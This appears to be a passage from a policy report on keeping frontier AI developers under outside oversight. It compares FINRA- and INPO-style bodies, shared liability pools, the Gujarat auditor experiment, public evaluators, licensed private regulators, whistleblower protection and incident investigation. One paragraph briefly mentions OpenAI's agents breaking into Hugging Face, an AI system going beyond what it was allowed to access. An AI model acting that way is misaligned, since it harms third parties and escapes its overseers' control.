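*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American brokerage that trades with the public must join FINRA and obey its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry and must approve major changes to its rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine members or ban them from the business, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

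Thomas wants Congress to create a similar arrangement for the most powerful AI models. Developers above a certain size would have to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body most of them already belong to, and a new federal agency would supervise it. For example, if a model scored above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further tests and send the results to the forum before release. If it released the model anyway, the forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the forum failed to act.

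Compulsory membership would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause, because its American competitors would have to follow the same rules. It would not bind foreign developers that stayed out of the American market. The forum could pay market salaries from members' fees and update its tests faster than Congress can pass a law.

One danger is that an industry association may fail to police its own members. FINRA's predecessor, a dealers' association, was supposed to police the Nasdaq stock market, but in 1994 researchers found that dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC later required more public representation on the association's governing bodies.

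An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board and great political influence. Thomas thinks independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a willing agency could counter the members' influence. Thomas also thinks a dozen companies would be easier for officials to watch closely than FINRA's 3,000 members. But the officials would need enough expertise to know when to reject the forum's rules. Without it, the agency would be in the position McCarty described.

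The table compares the two existing models with the situation of AI developers in the United States.

| | INPO | FINRA | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 | More than 3,000 | Perhaps a dozen |
| Must companies join? | No, but a plant outside INPO might be uninsurable | Yes | No compulsory body exists |
| Who sees the findings? | Members' chief executives and NEIL, and the NRC in serious cases | FINRA and the SEC, with disciplinary cases made public | Mainly the developer, which sends summaries to some states |
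| Who can stop a member from operating? | The NRC | FINRA or the SEC | No agency has a specific power to do so |

An INPO for AI would need less legislation than Thomas's plan, because developers could agree to inspect one another. Trade secrets would be a serious obstacle, since an engineer inspecting a rival AI developer might learn how to build a better model. In 1979, most electric utilities were local monopolies, so nothing an engineer saw in another company's control room would help win customers. The problem may be manageable for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and a body with permanent inspectors would not need to borrow rivals' staff.

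The lack of a regulator with the NRC's powers is harder to overcome. If an American AI inspectorate faced a case like Peach Bottom, it could send letters for two years, but no agency could then shut down the developer's operations. A European inspectorate would have stronger backing because the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the market.

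### Do AI developers share one another's losses?

The law is one reason nuclear operators have a stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurance covers the first $500 million of harm to the public from an accident. If that runs out, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, whoever caused the accident. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it led to the creation of INPO.

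That explanation is too simple, because the maximum contribution in 1979 was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it substantially until 1988. The operators probably had more reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close their plants. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima later showed that this fear was reasonable.

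AI developers depend less on one another's safety. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no law made other developers pay for the damage, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to one of them. A small accident at one developer may therefore bring business to its competitors. If a disaster killed thousands of people, governments might restrict every advanced model, which would hurt all developers. But a company under pressure to release its next model may give that risk little weight because no such disaster has happened.

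Congress could give AI developers a financial stake in each other's safety. Suppose each developer had to pay for the first $500 million of harm from its own models, and all developers split the cost of any further harm in proportion to revenue, up to a total of $15 billion. A developer with 20% of the industry's revenue could owe $2.9 billion for a competitor's accident. It would have good reason to demand inspections of its competitors and to report a dangerous model before release.

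Shared losses could also encourage developers to protect one another after an accident. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital, every developer in the pool would save money by arguing that the attack would have succeeded without the model. The developer responsible would pay only part of the bill, which could make it more careless unless its premiums rose with its risk. NEIL can set premiums this way because INPO grades nuclear plants, but insurers have no comparable grades for AI developers.

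## Designs that keep internal governance answerable

Insurers could charge careless AI developers more if an organization graded developers, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades nuclear plants. But a grade would mean little if each developer could choose and pay a lenient grader. Most companies do choose and pay their own auditors, and an experiment with factories in India measured how badly this can mislead a regulator.

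### Auditors the company cannot choose

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat, India, went to court because the government had failed to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering yearly third-party audits of polluting plants (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). The rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board recertified them every two years, and they could lose their certificates for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

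But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities during 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes at the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

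- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

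The colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how dishonest the ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

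The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board threatened closure or ordered a power cut in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

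Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits which plant. But by 2019 the board still had not introduced on-site checks of the auditors' work. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have held the checks back. If the auditors' influence was the cause, this was a form of regulatory capture.

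Random assignment and back-checks address the regulator's dependence on what a firm chooses to show it, but they would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it cannot measure whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate". It could repeat a specific test, such as whether a model helps with a biological weapon, if the developer had kept that version of the model. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms to choose from, while few organisations can test the most capable AI models.

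### Who chooses the auditor under the AI laws of 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must have an auditor with technical expertise in AI safety examine their compliance with the law and their internal controls every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

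The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, explains that the payment may not depend on the result and that the two parties may have no other financial interest in each other. The auditor also sees unredacted versions of documents that the developer redacts for publication, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

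These are real safeguards, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report could cost the auditor $10 million in future fees, even though no single payment depends on the findings. Gujarat's old system also required qualified auditors, and it failed. Large audit firms may have more to lose from a scandal than the small firms in Gujarat did. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in a market with few firms, but they think recent American history shows reputation is not enough without public oversight.

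The content of the audit is another weakness. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether developers comply with their own standards, which may be vague. The law therefore makes it harder for developers to break their promises but does little to stop company practice from becoming the public standard.

The centre also reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but that the state dropped the requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. This looks like the kind of shift Carpenter and Moss describe, though a critic would still need to show that the industry's arguments caused it. Illinois kept its requirement despite fierce lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

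California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its sponsor. A developer that dislikes the available verifiers can choose not to use one. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for the assessments. Those standards could have given verifiers a benchmark other than company practice.

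A second California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, the bill covered only audits required by state statute. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, doesn't require any audits, so a registry with this limit would apply to few audits of frontier AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could learn about internal models that never reach the market, which quarterly summaries to a state may barely describe. But the company would control the evaluator's access and could end the arrangement, unless a law or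 contract prevented it. An evaluator who works with the company's engineers every day may also come to share their view of what is safe. The White House accord, which promises an external auditor without defining the auditor's independence, would not prevent either problem.

### Evaluators who work for the public

A government can avoid the problem of who pays the auditor by doing the audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for civil aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, where safety claims were expensive to check, and where the auditor had to see sensitive information.

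Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI models, especially white-box tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and grey-box tests, which have partial access to them. Private auditors, overseen by the public body, could handle most black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, as well as audits of security and company governance. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, the public body might need hundreds of employees.

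The study describes what governments do but does not measure which arrangements work best. It assumes that governance is effective when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks. Some of its measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about a risk. It lists aviation safety as a field with high public involvement, yet American manufacturers approve most of the certification work on their own aircraft, so a public body can hold the final authority while seeing little of the evidence.

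Even so, the central recommendation fits McCarty's argument about expertise, because officials who can run their own tests do not have to accept the developer's description of its model.

But more inspectors will not necessarily change what companies do. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives early results from a second experiment in the same Gujarat project. The researchers hired retired officials to double government inspections at each plant, from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

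Resident inspectors would bring public expertise closer to a company's daily work. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors to another nuclear plant after at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the staff. An inspector of AI systems could attend release meetings, read test results before managers summarise them, and ask why the company had given a model more access to its systems. But resident inspectors can still miss serious damage. Davis-Besse had them during the years when acid ate through its reactor lid, and they did not look at the damaged part in time.

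Good inspectors will also be expensive, because developers want to hire the same people. If an agency employed 300 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each per year, it would spend $150 million a year. A 0.2% levy on developers' revenue would cover this if their combined revenue were $75 billion. Higher pay would make inspectors less tempted to leave for a developer, although no agency is likely to match the industry's highest salaries. Limits on the jobs inspectors can take after they leave could also help.

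Companies can weaken a capable public body by lobbying to cut its budget. A levy on the companies protects that budget only if they do not negotiate its terms. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its medical device fees and review time targets with the industry every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to press for faster decisions.

### Private regulators that compete for licences

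Governments may never hire enough experts to write good technical rules for AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want and let private companies act as regulators and work out how to achieve them. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which could become a client of these regulators.

The government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or a reasonably low rate of accidents in automated vehicles. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieved it. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators against the chosen outcome.

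A private regulator of banks, for instance, might require each bank to let the regulator's software sample transactions and check how the bank's AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage this kind of invention, which they doubt governments would produce. They also want to stop industry standards bodies from making value judgments that belong to elected governments. If their proposal worked as intended, it would prevent company practice from becoming the public standard by default. They do not claim it would work in every situation.

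The design depends on what makes a private regulator careful. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this in *Both Eyes Open*, using a model in which AI companies race to build a valuable system. A company that skips safety work moves faster, but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. Suppose two companies compete, skipping safety makes a company 50% faster, and safety work costs little compared with the prize. Both companies would then be better off if both were careful, as long as careless work had more than a one-in-three chance of disaster. But competition would push them towards careless work unless that chance was above about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the "dilemma zone". Its limits are high because the calculation counts only the companies' own losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want careful work at much lower levels of risk.

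A regulator can change how careful the companies choose to be if it is likely enough to catch careless work. It either pays for good tests and staff or saves the money and detects nothing, and the companies see which before they decide.

How the government pays regulators determines which kind survives. In the simplified example below, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit for each company it oversees, and the government pays up to 3. Good tests lead a company to work safely, while a company with a careless regulator cuts corners.

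| When the government pays 3 units | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only for catching unsafe work | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed unsafe work | 2 | 0 |

Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe work fails once they are good enough to deter it. They then have nothing to catch, so they lose money and have no reason to keep investing in tests. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" because these reward a regulator when companies behave well.

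This requires the government to discover what the regulator missed. Let d be the chance that it does so, g the payment and k the cost of good tests. The careless regulator then earns g × (1 − d) on average and the careful one earns g − k, so careful work pays only if

d × g > k.

With a payment of 3 and a cost of 1, the government must discover more than a third of the failures. If it discovers a quarter, the careless regulator earns 2.25 and the careful one only 2. A bigger payment could compensate for weak detection, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead regulators to slow down companies whose work carries little risk. They also find that regulatory markets balance safety and speed better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. The government would still have to build the expertise to monitor the market closely.

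Their baseline model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but there may be only a dozen frontier AI developers. The proposal looks most vulnerable here, because a private regulator with three clients could lose most of its income if the largest one left for a more lenient competitor. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

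Bova and colleagues raise the possibility that developers might also buy the companies that regulate them. The government could forbid such purchases and assign regulators at random, as Gujarat did with auditors. But random assignment would weaken the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods. The government could instead make regulators compete on accuracy by assigning more developers to those whose test results hold up when repeated.

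Licensing is supposed to stop regulators from competing to be lenient, because a regulator that fails to deliver the required outcome can lose its licence. That threat is credible for payment fraud, where the government can count failures every month. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a lenient regulator of frontier AI could have a perfect record for years.

### Protecting people inside the company

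Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of dangers they did not report to the FAA. Protecting such employees addresses the main weakness of delegated approval, which is that they depend on the company.

One option is a safety officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. American mutual funds already have a comparable role, the chief compliance officer. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, only the board can remove this officer, and a majority of its independent directors must agree. At least once a year, the officer also meets those directors without managers present. An AI developer could give its safety officer the same protection, along with the power to delay a release. A stronger version would require the board to tell the regulator whenever it removes the officer or overrules a delay, and to explain why.

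There is little evidence that this improves safety. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has an excellent record, but it faces no commercial pressure. In a company, managers can weaken a protected officer without dismissing anyone. They can appoint someone agreeable, cut the team's budget or leave the officer out of early decisions. They can also retaliate against more junior staff, as the expert panel on Boeing warned, so protecting only the officer leaves the engineers who find the problems unprotected.

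Direct access to the board has a similar limit. Directors can stop a release only if they understand the danger, and managers may have edited an officer's report before the board hears it. Directors also owe duties to the company, whose interests may differ from the public's when a delay is expensive.

State whistleblower laws protect employees who report problems at AI developers. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees there can also call a state hotline. In California, employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

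Research on corporate fraud suggests that rewards help too. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain some of that gap, and fraud is easier to recognise than an unsafe AI model. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may not know whether the law protects that opinion. The frontier AI industry is also small, so someone who wins a lawsuit against one developer may struggle to find work at another.

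### Bringing in outsiders after something goes wrong

Mandatory incident reports give a regulator facts that a company might prefer to keep private. The Illinois law requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

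A reporting deadline cannot ensure that a report is complete, as the Cruise case showed, so penalizing false reports may do more good than shortening the deadline. Regulators can also compare a company's account with reports from customers and victims, such as Hugging Face's disclosure of the July attack. If a developer alone decides what counts as an "incident", it could avoid reporting a near miss, so the law needs a definition that others can check.

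After a serious accident, the regulator may have its own mistakes to hide. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but does not certify aircraft or write aviation rules, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Independent investigation is one of the few ways to correct assumptions that regulators and firms share. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima, for example, could question the regulators' assumptions about long blackouts.

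The National Transportation Safety Board needs the manufacturer's knowledge, so it lets companies such as Boeing help gather facts, but not write the analysis. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug investigation after the company discussed the case with reporters. It could do this because it controls the investigation. However, its recommendations do not bind the FAA, and it usually acts after people have been hurt. No American body has the same job for general-purpose AI models. To do that job well, investigators would need the power to make developers preserve the model and its records after an incident.

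Public-interest groups can act earlier if they have access to the evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite, who developed responsive regulation, wanted such groups to see the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. A group with these powers could expose a regulator that had become too friendly with an industry. It could also tell whether a voluntary programme was working, which would make it harder to use a weak programme to head off a law.

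Gujarat's audits began with the farmers' case, which shows what access to the courts can achieve, though industry later asked the court to reconsider the audits. Illinois and New York, by contrast, expressly bar private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. Such a bar protects developers from weak or opportunistic claims, but it also leaves nobody else to enforce the law if an attorney general is reluctant to act.

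Giving a group a seat may change little if the group cannot match the companies' specialists. The European committee that writes AI standards faces the same risk. Public funding would help, but the official who distributes it could favour undemanding groups. Companies can also fund groups that share their views. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat, so that members of the public could replace a representative who had grown too close to the industry.

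| Remedy | Route to capture it blocks | Strength of evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, fixed pay and back-checks | Dependence on the firm's knowledge | Strong for pollution, from one randomised experiment, but untested for AI | Needs results that a second team can measure and a regulator willing to punish |
| Compulsory audits by an auditor the firm hires | Dependence on the firm's knowledge | Weak, since a similar system failed in Gujarat | The auditor wants to keep the client and may only check the firm's own promises |
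| Embedded outside evaluators | Dependence on the firm's knowledge, especially about internal models | Untested | The firm controls access and may be able to end the arrangement |
| Public evaluators and resident inspectors | Dependence on the firm's knowledge, and delegated approval | Moderate, from comparisons between industries and a mixed nuclear record | Budget cuts, job offers and shared assumptions |
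| Competing licensed regulators | Company practice becoming the public standard | Theoretical | A few large clients can reward leniency, and rare disasters reveal failures too late |
| Protected safety officers who report to the board | Delegated approval | Thin | The firm can appoint someone agreeable or withhold resources |
| Whistleblower protection | Delegated approval, and dependence on the firm's knowledge | Moderate for fraud, limited for safety | Employees still risk their careers, and unsafe judgements are harder to prove than fraud |
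| Compulsory incident reports | Dependence on the firm's knowledge | Moderate, from aviation and road vehicles | The firm writes the report and may leave out the worst facts |
| Independent accident investigation | Shared careers and assumptions | Good case evidence, but no controlled comparison | Usually starts after the harm, and its recommendations may not bind anyone |
| Seats and legal rights for public-interest groups | Forestalling, and shared careers and assumptions | Limited to individual cases | Groups may lack experts, money or independence |
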